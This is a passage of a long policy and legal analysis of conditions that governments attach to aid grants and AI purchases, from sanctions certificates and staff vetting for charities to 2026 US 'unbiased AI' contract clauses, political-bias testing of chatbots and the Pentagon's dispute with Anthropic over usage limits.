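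The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, which brought the case, set out the terms in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement With Norwegian Not-For-Profit*. Each year NPA certified that, to the best of its current knowledge, it had given no material support in the previous ten years to anyone who commits or promotes terrorism. It also promised to take all reasonable steps to avoid giving such support in future, and to check names against the Treasury's sanctions list. Material support included training and expert advice, as it does in criminal law.

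Two projects contradicted the certificates. From 2001 to 2008 NPA cleared mines in Iran for an oil development and trained Iranian soldiers to do the same. That work ended years before the 2012 grant, but part of it fell within the ten-year period. From 2012 to 2016 NPA funded a project in Gaza that taught people aged 15 to 28 to organise, debate, negotiate and resolve conflicts. Some participants belonged to Hamas or two other listed Palestinian groups. The lessons resembled those the plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* had wanted to give the PKK.

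The United States had not paid for either project, so it could not accuse NPA of misspending its money. It relied instead on the False Claims Act, a civil law that Congress passed in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union army. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government does not have to prove intent to deceive.

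Under this law, the false certificate created the liability. The government argued that USAID would not have made the grants if it had known about Iran and Gaza, and that NPA had therefore obtained them by a false statement. A charity might receive $1 million to dig wells and spend all of it on wells. If a court accepts that the agency would have refused the grant had it known the truth, the government can still claim the whole $1 million as its loss and ask for $3 million.

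NPA settled in March 2018 for $2.025 million, a sum based on what it could afford. It admitted that both projects were inconsistent with its certificates, and agreed to have outside auditors check its compliance and to share their findings with any American agency that funded it and asked for them. NPA said it had believed the certificate covered only American-funded work, whereas USAID said it covered everything the charity did. NPA's explanation is believable, but the passages prosecutors quoted don't limit the certificate to American-funded work. A court might have given more weight to the words "to the best of its current knowledge", but no court ruled on them because NPA settled.

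The case against NPA began with a private lawsuit rather than with USAID. David Abrams, a lawyer and self-described "pro-Israel activist", filed it in 2015 for the Zionist Advocacy Center, and the government joined later. The False Claims Act lets a private party sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. In an unrelated case that the Justice Department settled with a student recruitment company, that part came to $240,500. The prosecutors in the NPA case had settled a similar one with the American University of Beirut in 2017.

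Private lawsuits make a certificate riskier for a charity than an ordinary promise to a donor. Even if the officials who manage a grant are satisfied with the charity's work, a political opponent can search its old projects for something that contradicts the certificate, and sue. The government can ask a court to dismiss the suit, but the charity can't make it do so. The act also covers companies that sell to the government, so an AI developer that signs a false certificate about its model would face the same risk.

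A government has good reason to ask whether the organisations it funds also train Hamas members. NPA, for its part, could have asked what the certificate meant or declined the grant. But a certificate that covers all of an organisation's work gives one donor a veto over projects that other donors fund. USAID could have protected its own money by asking NPA for a narrower promise about the work USAID paid for.

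### Vetting partners and the people who receive aid

An organisation that signs a certificate checks names itself, usually against public lists, but under USAID's partner vetting system it sent the names to the government. USAID was already vetting partners in the West Bank and Gaza when it proposed the system in 2007, and it later ran a trial with the State Department in Guatemala, Kenya, Lebanon, the Philippines and Ukraine. Applicants supplied the birth dates and identity numbers of "key individuals", meaning senior people in their own organisation and in their local partners. Officials then searched for these people in intelligence databases that the applicants could not see, and someone who failed might never learn exactly why.

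The US government argued that vetting was needed because public lists are incomplete, since intelligence agencies suspect many people they have not publicly named. American aid organisations replied that collecting personal details for their government would make them look like its informants. This fear was realistic, because Al-Shabaab had accused aid agencies of spying when it expelled them from Somalia. The organisations' campaign helped reduce the planned system from an immediate worldwide launch to a trial in five countries, but it did not end vetting.

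A more basic objection to checking the people who receive aid is that it conflicts with the principle of impartiality, since a person on a sanctions list can be as hungry as anyone else. The European Commission has accepted this for humanitarian aid. Under its guidance on EU sanctions, organisations do not have to vet people they have identified as in need. Development projects have less protection because they often involve cash, loans or training over several years, which a donor may find harder to justify giving to a listed person.

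France tried to go further in December 2021, when its foreign ministry issued guidelines requiring organisations to check everyone who received money through projects funded by French public donors. According to Coordination SUD, a network of French aid organisations, this included staff, partners, service providers, suppliers and the final recipients of aid. The government told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that because of exceptions, only a limited number of projects would require checks on final recipients. It also said that its grants took account of the extra cost.

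Coordination SUD and seven other organisations, including Action Contre la Faim and Médecins du Monde, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to strike down the guidelines. They argued that the ministry was demanding more than the law required. According to another Coordination SUD statement, 32 member organisations supported the case. The court annulled the guidelines on 10 February 2023 because existing law contained no duty to screen.

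The victory was clear but narrow, because the court ruled on what the law required at the time. That left open whether a donor could write screening into its own funding rules, and the French development agency did so later that year. Under the rules in AFD (2023), the agency decides case by case whether to exempt final recipients whom an organisation cannot reasonably screen. They include people without identity papers and people whose identity the organisation must protect, such as those living with HIV or in danger because of their gender identity. The organisation must justify each exemption when it applies for the money. The compliance department then gives an opinion, and the agency's board or a specialised committee decides.

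The organisations therefore still had to screen recipients, with exceptions for some of the people whom a name check would harm most. These exceptions do not address the objection that screening is not impartial, because a listed person who has papers and needs no anonymity can still lose help. Small organisations may also find it easier to choose other recipients than to argue for an exemption before a donor's board.

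### Pledges about speech

American organisations are better protected against conditions on what they say, because the First Amendment protects them even when they take public money. The leading cases arose from a 2003 law that provided billions of dollars to fight HIV abroad. Congress barred the use of the money to promote prostitution and required any organisation that received it to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. It exempted the World Health Organization and other UN agencies from the policy requirement, which became known as the anti-prostitution pledge.

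Several American groups accepted the first condition but challenged the pledge. They did not want to support prostitution, but they worked with sex workers to prevent HIV and feared that condemning them would make this work harder. They also worried about having to censor privately funded discussions of how best to protect sex workers from infection.

The Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to two in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). The Court held that a government may set conditions that define the programme it is paying for, but may not use the money to control speech "outside the contours of the program itself". Two older cases show the difference. In 1991 the Court had let the government forbid abortion counselling within a family planning programme it funded, because clinics could still offer it separately with other money.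 In 1984 it had struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that took federal funds, because a station could not avoid the ban by using private money for its editorials.

The pledge failed this test because an organisation cannot oppose prostitution while it spends federal money and take no position the rest of the time. The first condition already kept federal money away from promoting prostitution, so the pledge must have had another purpose. The government argued, citing *Holder*, that its grants would free private money for such promotion. The Court answered that the government had no evidence that its money merely replaced private funds. The Court had been much less demanding in *Holder*, where it accepted a similar argument about training the PKK.

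Chief Justice Roberts admitted that the line is unclear, since a government can describe almost any condition as part of its programme. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought the pledge was a sensible way to choose partners who shared the government's aims. He suggested that a campaign for healthy eating need not hire a society of gourmets that has nothing against healthy food but does not insist on it. He had a point about efficiency, but the government can judge an organisation by its project plans and results, which are usually better evidence of its suitability than a statement of belief.

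The 2013 ruling did not settle whether the government could demand the pledge from foreign affiliates. Large aid organisations often work abroad through separately registered bodies that share their name and logo, and the government continued to demand the pledge from them. The case returned to the Supreme Court in 2020, and this time the government won by five votes to three.

The majority held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, and that an affiliate legally separate from its American partner cannot claim the partner's rights. The American groups argued that the public would attribute the affiliate's pledge to them. The majority answered that the groups had chosen to affiliate with foreign bodies, and that the government was not forcing them to endorse anything. Justice Breyer, who also dissented in *Holder*, argued that the American groups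 were defending their own right to speak, and that they could hardly stay neutral in Washington while an organisation with the same name condemned prostitution in Kenya.

Breyer's argument better reflects how people understand an international charity, but the majority's rule is easier to apply. Under that rule, protection depends on where an organisation is registered. An American organisation that sends its own staff abroad can refuse the pledge and keep its grant, but its Kenyan affiliate has to sign or do without the money.

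By the same test, an American agency could specify how a chatbot it pays for should answer the agency's own staff. It would have more trouble justifying a contract term that controlled what the company's chatbot told everyone else. The cases concerned grants rather than purchases, so this is only an analogy. A foreign AI company would probably have no such protection for what it says outside the United States.

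### The Mexico City policy in 2026

The United States has taken advantage of foreign groups' weaker position for decades. Under the Mexico City policy, which the Reagan administration announced in 1984, foreign organisations could not take certain American funds if they promoted abortion. *The Trump Administration’s Latest Expansion of the Mexico City Policy*, an analysis by the American health research organisation KFF, explains that the ban applied to all their money, including money from other donors. They could not use any of it to offer information about abortion as a method of family planning or to lobby their own governments to legalise abortion. Republican presidents have imposed the policy and Democratic ones have lifted it, so the advice a clinic was allowed to give could change with an American election.

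President Trump restored the policy in January 2025 and greatly expanded it a year later. The Council on Foundations' *Mexico City Policy* records that three new rules took effect on 26 February 2026. One covers abortion, and another covers "gender ideology", which according to KFF's *The Mexico City Policy* includes providing gender-affirming care and seeking legal protections based on gender identity. The third covers what the government calls "discriminatory equity ideology" and unlawful diversity programmes. The Federal Register notice (2026) states that the aim is to align foreign aid with the administration's policy, and it makes agreement to the terms a general condition of receiving aid.

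Think Global Health estimates that the new rules cover about $30 billion of aid a year, which is all American foreign assistance except military aid. The 2017 version covered a little over $7 billion. The new rules also apply to American organisations, international bodies and foreign governments. The Center for Reproductive Rights, which opposes them, warns that recipients could lose money just for mentioning abortion, gender identity or diversity. Officials may read the rules more narrowly, but organisations that depend on the money still have a strong reason to avoid these subjects, just as many avoided areas controlled by listed groups.

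An elected government may decide what its aid pays for, and the 2013 ruling would allow it to bar abortion services from an American-funded clinic. American organisations have a good argument against any term that restricts what they say with private money. Foreign organisations have almost no such argument after the 2020 ruling, and neither do foreign governments. They can refuse the money, but a health ministry that relies on it for HIV drugs could not do so without harming its patients.

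### Staff lists in Gaza and the West Bank

MSF, the medical charity, gets most of its money from private donations, so few governments can influence it through grants. Israel could put pressure on it in another way, because it controls all the crossings into Gaza and the West Bank. In December 2024 the Israeli government approved a new registration system for international aid organisations working with Palestinians, which required them to hand over details of their Palestinian staff. A committee led by the Ministry of Diaspora Affairs decides which organisations may register.

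*High Court upholds rules* (Hasson, 2026), a report in the newspaper Haaretz, lists the grounds for refusal. They include support for armed struggle against Israel, but also activity that "delegitimises" the country and a call by the organisation or its staff in the past seven years to boycott it.

On 30 December 2025 Israel notified 37 organisations, including MSF, Oxfam and the Norwegian Refugee Council, that their registrations had expired. They had 60 days to supply the lists or stop work.

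Israel argues that Hamas had used aid organisations as cover and that nobody had screened their staff properly before the war. Israel National News reports that the Supreme Court later found that security screening belongs to "the core sovereign powers of the State" and that an organisation's own checks cannot replace it. Any state at war would want to know whether an enemy fighter is driving a lorry through its checkpoint, and an aid agency lacks the intelligence information to find out and has little incentive to try.

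The organisations answered that the lists could get people killed. MSF said that 1,700 health workers, including 15 of its own staff, had been killed since October 2023. Many organisations also said that European privacy law barred them from handing over the data. Sparks reports in The New Humanitarian that the UN and senior American officials had rejected Israel's claims of widespread infiltration and diversion. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the organisations also objected that the demand violated their neutrality and independence.

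MSF changed its position twice within a few weeks. After refusing for months to share staff names, it offered in late January 2026 to provide a limited list of staff who agreed to it. In return, it wanted Israel to use the names only for registration, leave MSF in charge of its staff and supplies, and stop what MSF called defamation. Someone leaked the offer letter, and the offer divided the organisation. Mohammed Abu Mughaisib, MSF's former deputy medical coordinator in Gaza, thought that Israel probably knew the names already and that patients would suffer far more if MSF left. A Palestinian colleague doubted that staff could consent freely when refusing might lead to them losing their jobs and their patients dying. Staff also told Sparks that Israeli officials had responded to the offer by asking for the names of Gaza health ministry employees whom MSF supported.

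On 30 January MSF announced that it had not obtained the assurances and would share nothing. Middle East Eye reported that Israel's foreign ministry accused MSF of breaking a public commitment. MSF says the offer always had conditions, and its published statements support this. But the offer probably weakened the principle that the names were too dangerous to share, and it separated MSF for a week from the other organisations that were refusing.

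The organisations then turned to the Israeli courts. On 27 February the Supreme Court temporarily suspended the order to stop work. The Norwegian Refugee Council welcomed the decision in a statement that day, *Palestine* (2026), but pointed out that it did not restore visas or reopen access. MSF had been unable to bring in supplies since the beginning of January, and its last international staff had to leave by 1 March.

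The court rejected the petition on 19 May and gave the organisations 30 days to hand over the lists or stop operating. The court called the demand "a limited and proportionate measure", according to The Jerusalem Post. It also held that European privacy law permits some transfers of employee data for security reasons. On 9 June a group of governments urged Israel not to implement the law in its current form (Spain's Foreign Ministry, *Joint statement on humanitarian access in Gaza and the registration law*, 2026).

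Aid groups were still working in Gaza after losing registration. Felipe Ribero, MSF's head of mission, said after the ruling that local staff were still treating patients with medicine the organisation had saved, but that he did not know how it would resupply, Al Arabiya reported. Hasson found that other unregistered groups were buying food and equipment inside Gaza, where shortages had driven up prices. MSF had kept its staff list private, and its medical work suffered badly as a result.

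Handing over the names might not have secured access. Sparks reports that Israel still denied requests from some registered organisations, and that several aid workers knew of at least one such organisation that had to dismiss staff at the authorities' request. By March 2026 Israel had approved 30 organisations and rejected 19.

Security is a much stronger reason for checking names than for punishing speech. Israel could check whether a nurse belongs to Hamas without asking whether her employer supports a boycott. Justice Ruth Ronnen drew a similar distinction at a July hearing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court urges international aid groups to withdraw registration petitions*. Israel had refused to register Save the Children partly because of public statements Israel considered delegitimising. Ronnen said the state's case was more straightforward where an organisation had links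 to Hamas, and the meaning of "delegitimisation" was more open to dispute. The judges nevertheless urged Save the Children and the other petitioners to withdraw their petitions, signalling that they saw no grounds to intervene.

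## US federal purchasing rules for "unbiased" AI

A government can attach conditions when it buys a chatbot. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Officials have since spent more than a year turning those principles into contract terms.

Such terms can change a model's behaviour for the government alone or for every customer. An agency can ask for a special system prompt or filter in the version its own staff use, which leaves other customers' answers alone. If the behaviour it objects to comes from post-training, the developer may find it cheaper to retrain the one model it sells to everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government. Many agencies buy through resellers, who cannot change the model and have to ask the developer to do it. A developer that hopes for federal sales may also change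 its model before anyone asks, which leaves outsiders no contract term to examine.

### Executive Order 14319

Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) for distorting what models produce. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures. The order does not name the model, but the description fits Google's Gemini, which caused an outcry with similar pictures. Brookings, a think tank critical of the order, suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias in training.

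The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully. It must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

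That last exception makes the order less strict than its title suggests. A vendor can meet its duty to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so it could argue that a slant it had disclosed was allowed. But the ban on manipulating answers in favour of "dogmas" has no such exception, and the order does not specify how the two provisions interact.

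Each new contract must require the model to comply. If the vendor fails to fix a violation within a reasonable time and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays the cost of decommissioning the system.

### What agencies ask vendors to disclose

The Office of Management and Budget set out the details on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo covers any language model that an agency buys, except in national security systems, where it only encourages agencies to follow the rules. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires two years after its date unless the office's director decides otherwise.

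At a minimum, an agency must ask for:

- the acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model;
- tutorials or similar guidance for users;
- a way for users to send feedback about answers that violate the principles.

Agencies must also set up their own process for staff to report offending answers. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default.

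An agency can request "enhanced" disclosures if it wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot. These disclosures include system prompts, the types of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and any training done outside the United States. Under the rules, agencies should avoid demanding model weights where they can.

According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, the memo reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts than like the order's attack on "wokeness". That seems right, because most careful buyers would want these documents whatever their politics.

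One enhanced disclosure covers changes that a developer made to comply with regulation from any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". This could help a federal agency find out whether a model with Chinese origins was trained to pass China's refusal test. But the wording also covers the European Union and the American states. Commenting on a later draft contract clause, the law firm Baker Botts warned that state laws increasingly require companies to test for demographic bias and that federal officials might treat such testing as prohibited ideology. A company could therefore end up reporting changes it made to comply with a state law to an agency that disapproves of them.

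The memo has no matching item for changes that federal officials requested. Vendors also send their disclosures to the agency, not the public, so ordinary users may learn nothing about foreign or domestic pressure to change the model.

### Why the word "material" matters

Agencies should also mark the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". The memo's stated reason is to support termination when a vendor won't correct a violation. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, the law behind the case against Norwegian People's Aid, because a false statement creates liability only if it was material to the government's decision to pay.

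Suppose a vendor reports that its tests found no political slant, while its engineers have results that show a large one. A former engineer could sue on the government's behalf and cite the contract as evidence that the false report was material. However, the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive. If the government knew about a violation and kept paying, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

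Liability seems most likely for false statements about plain facts, such as whether the vendor ran a test or changed the model for a foreign regulator. Proving that a vendor knowingly lied when it called its model "neutral" would be much harder, since people disagree about what the word means.

Some agencies have made the risk larger than the memo requires. The memo appears to apply the label mainly to disclosures, but the clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which took effect in May, applies it to compliance with the principles themselves. Under that clause, a model must not by default promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The contractor must test for bias with questions that the government approves and repeat the tests every year. It must also correct, at its own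 expense, any systematic bias that officials identify, if necessary by adjusting the model. The department can withhold payment if the contractor does not meet these requirements.

No model could meet that standard if it were applied literally, because even an accurate answer about vaccines disadvantages the viewpoint that they cause autism. The clause also requires factual accuracy, so a sensible official would not object to that answer, but the contractor has to rely on the official's good judgment.

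### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy through, so its standard terms affect far more sales than a single department's terms do. The GSA published three versions of an AI clause in 2026.

The first, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared on 6 March and went well beyond political neutrality. It gave the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The Pentagon demanded a similar "any lawful use" term in its dispute with Anthropic.

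The ban on refusals did not require a vendor to retrain its model or alter its weights. It would mainly have affected usage policies, system prompts and filters, which a company can change quickly. Refusals that came from post-training could apparently have stayed. But an agency would have struggled to tell whether a given refusal came from post-training or from a policy, prompt or filter, and a vendor would have had reason to remove any refusal that might have violated the ban.

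Contractors objected, and GSA dropped both terms from its second draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), three lawyers who advise contractors, explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new licence covered only the work defined in each contract. But they found that the duty to be unbiased had become stricter. Contractors now had to "ensure" compliance instead of making "commercial efforts", and the draft listed training data, fine-tuning and system prompts among the ways a company might introduce ideology.

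GSA then received more than 75 comments on the rule. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that the software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it, arguing that a platform should not be held responsible for other companies' models. A coalition of contractors wrote that firms in this position "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". This objection is reasonable because a reseller can promise to pass on complaints but has no control over training.

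GSA released the final text at the end of September. It drops the ban on building in partisan judgments and most references to the "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort required | "Commercial efforts" | "Ensure" | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Ideology | No manipulation in favour of "dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" | Mostly replaced by accuracy, objectivity and acknowledging uncertainty |
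| Suspension of the model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The government kept the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content". The March draft let it keep the test questions secret, and the June draft required it to reveal them only if it used the results against a contractor. Secret questions make cheating harder because a developer cannot train its model to pass them, but they also prevent the developer from checking whether the questions are fair.

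The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it before completing the formal process for making a regulation. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, that process was still to come, and GSA planned to add the clause to its large catalogue of standing supply contracts on 6 November.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah". She thought it reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also called it an improvement, but warned that officials could still read words such as "objectivity" broadly and try to coerce vendors.

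The executive order itself has not changed, and other agencies still use its full wording. On 20 October the Pentagon's head of contracting policy reminded officials that compliance was mandatory and sent them sample contract language for both principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A developer may therefore face a mild clause from GSA and a strict one from the Department of Energy for the same model. If it sells both agencies a single version, it has reason to meet the stricter clause.

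### How to measure political bias

All these terms depend on someone being able to measure a model's political slant. One common method, which the budget office's memo gives as an example, is to give the model a pair of prompts that differ only in their political side, such as requests for essays for and against stricter gun laws. A model that writes a persuasive essay for one side and a grudging one for the other is treating the two sides unequally.

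Anthropic used this method in an evaluation it published in November 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had instead asked questions whose wording ranged from neutral to politically charged, and checked the answers for particular faults, such as giving political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. Both companies used AI models to grade the answers, which makes large tests affordable, but a grader may share the slant it is supposed to detect. A company testing a model it sells also has a commercial interest in which questions are asked.

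Independent tests have generally found that AI models lean left. Justin Grimmer, a political scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues showed users answers from 24 models and asked whether each was biased and in which direction. Users saw all 24 as leaning at least slightly left, and even Democrats noticed a lean, according to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*. The study measures perception, so it would count an accurate answer as biased if enough users disliked it.

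The Washington Post instead put political questions to six leading models and counted which side's arguments appeared in the answers (Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and only right-leaning arguments once. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases. Even models marketed as conservative leaned left.

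The large difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini shows that developers can make a model present both sides. Doing so is reasonable for a question about tax rates but wrong for one about whether the Holocaust happened, because the truth-seeking principle requires the model to reject denial. A high score for balance is therefore good only if the questions are matters of opinion, and people disagree about which questions those are. One expert told Michigan Public (2025) that most of the supposedly "woke" answers they had seen conservatives cite were refusals to confirm conspiracy theories or racist claims.

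### Whether the order changed the answers

The Decoder concluded that Trump's campaign against "woke" AI had not changed models' leftward lean by June 2026. This is some evidence that the order had little effect on ordinary users, even three months after the deadline for agencies to update their policies. But the Post used different questions and models from earlier studies, so its test could have missed a moderate shift. The test also came before GSA's final clause.

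Even a clear shift would be hard to attribute to the order, because models' answers change for many reasons. According to Fortune (2025), a study of 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 US election found that the traits models associated with each candidate shifted over time, possibly in response to the news. Joe Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent" after Kamala Harris replaced him as the Democratic candidate, although no government had asked for this change.

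Researchers also can't put new questions to last year's version of a chatbot. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a chatbot's answers change often and vary between users, and that scholars studying their past effects generally have no record of them. Gemini's balance could come from the order, Google's embarrassment over the pictures, or a commercial wish to avoid politics, and the Post's figures fit all three explanations.

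A better test would repeat questions that many models answered before July 2025 and whose answers were saved. It would compare American companies that sell to the government with developers that have little hope of doing so. DeepSeek would be a useful comparison, since American agencies are unlikely to buy it and The Decoder lists it with OpenAI as the most left-leaning in the Post's test. If American models moved towards the centre and DeepSeek did not, the order would become a more plausible cause. DeepSeek's lean also weakens the theory that American companies deliberately put a left-wing worldview into their models. A common source, such as text on the web, could explain why a Chinese model leans the same way.

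### Letters from officials

Officials can pressure a company without buying anything from it. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers on President Trump. The Media Research Center (2025), a conservative campaign group, says two of its reports prompted his investigation.

The Supreme Court had set out the limits on such pressure a year earlier in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the NRA, a gun rights group, after a school shooting in Florida. The NRA alleged that she had privately offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the lawsuit to proceed, holding that officials may criticise speech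 and try to persuade others to reject it, but may not threaten to use their powers to punish or suppress it.

Courts distinguish persuasion from coercion by asking whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat. They consider the official's power over the recipient, the wording and tone, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. An attorney general can investigate and sue companies, so a letter from one carries more weight than a senator's complaint. But attorneys general must be able to ask about products that may mislead consumers. Bailey's letters would be easier to defend as questions about whether companies had described their chatbots honestly than as demands for kinder answers about the president.

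An AI company that sued would also have to show that its chatbot's answers are protected speech. Legal experts who spoke to The Spokesman-Review thought that pressure to change those answers may violate the First Amendment, citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media companies' choices over what to display. The argument looks stronger for answers that a developer deliberately shaped through guidelines than for ones it neither intended nor foresaw.

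The bigger obstacle may be that the company has to bring the case. In *Vullo*, the NRA sued over pressure on its insurers, which had settled with the regulator. An AI company under similar pressure can avoid a fight with an official who may later decide on its contracts, mergers or liability. It can quietly retrain its model, and users whose answers changed would probably never know.

### Who decides what is neutral

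The administration argues that it is a customer refusing to buy a slanted tool. In the order, the White House accepts that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. A company can still sell an unchanged model to everyone else. The Supreme Court's test for funding conditions also seems to allow terms that cover only the version an agency buys. Civil servants use these tools to draft letters and summarise evidence for people of every political view, so taxpayers have a fair claim to even-handed tools. The independent tests give some support to the complaint of slant. The Media Research Center also cites a study in which the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, warned that models might favour centre-left institutes over right-leaning ones and so influence who gets cited and funded.

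Critics answer that the buyer decides what counts as neutral. At the signing, Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" and encouraged all American companies to join in rejecting it, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). That seems to go beyond setting terms for what the government buys. The order names one ideology as an example of dogma, and the president's opponents tend to favour it. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, called the order "patently unconstitutional" in a letter urging AI companies to fight it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could come to mean whatever officials dislike.

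The Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the order, cites Amazon's 2019 lawsuit against the first Trump administration as a reason to worry about how officials might use this discretion. Amazon alleged that the president had used improper pressure to steer a $10 billion military computing contract to Microsoft because he disliked coverage in The Washington Post, which Amazon's founder owns. The suit was dismissed after the Pentagon replaced the contract and gave Amazon part of the work, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

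The critics' case is weaker when they treat the whole scheme as censorship. Most of the memo's requirements are for documents, and GSA removed its most intrusive terms when contractors complained. But companies won those changes largely by arguing that they could not comply, rather than that the government should not ask. That objection will weaken as developers get better at controlling how their models answer political questions. A future administration with other views could then keep the same contract terms and change only the test questions.

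## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Unlike the GSA, the Pentagon kept its demand that AI suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the government declared it a risk to national security and ordered federal agencies and military contractors to stop dealing with it. Two federal courts have since ruled on those orders, one for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon.

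Much of the public evidence comes from emails, memos and sworn statements that the two sides filed in court. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California described the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on facts that neither side contested.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security work, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

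Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the appeals court ruling in the dispute, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), lethal autonomous warfare could mean that a system running Claude identifies a target by itself, decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches the strike.

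In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI services contracts.

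Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit in his emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Better models could remove that objection. On surveillance, Anthropic's view was that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". A promise to obey the law therefore does not resolve this concern.

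### The ultimatum and the orders

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said his other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits.

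One threat implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use, while the other implied that the department needed it. It would make little sense to force a company to supply models that officials thought it might sabotage, and Judge Lin counted this against the government. The two threats are not strictly incompatible, though, since a department may fear a supplier because it depends on it.

On 26 February, Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted, though he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

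The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Soon afterwards Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts.

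The formal paperwork came later. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could control

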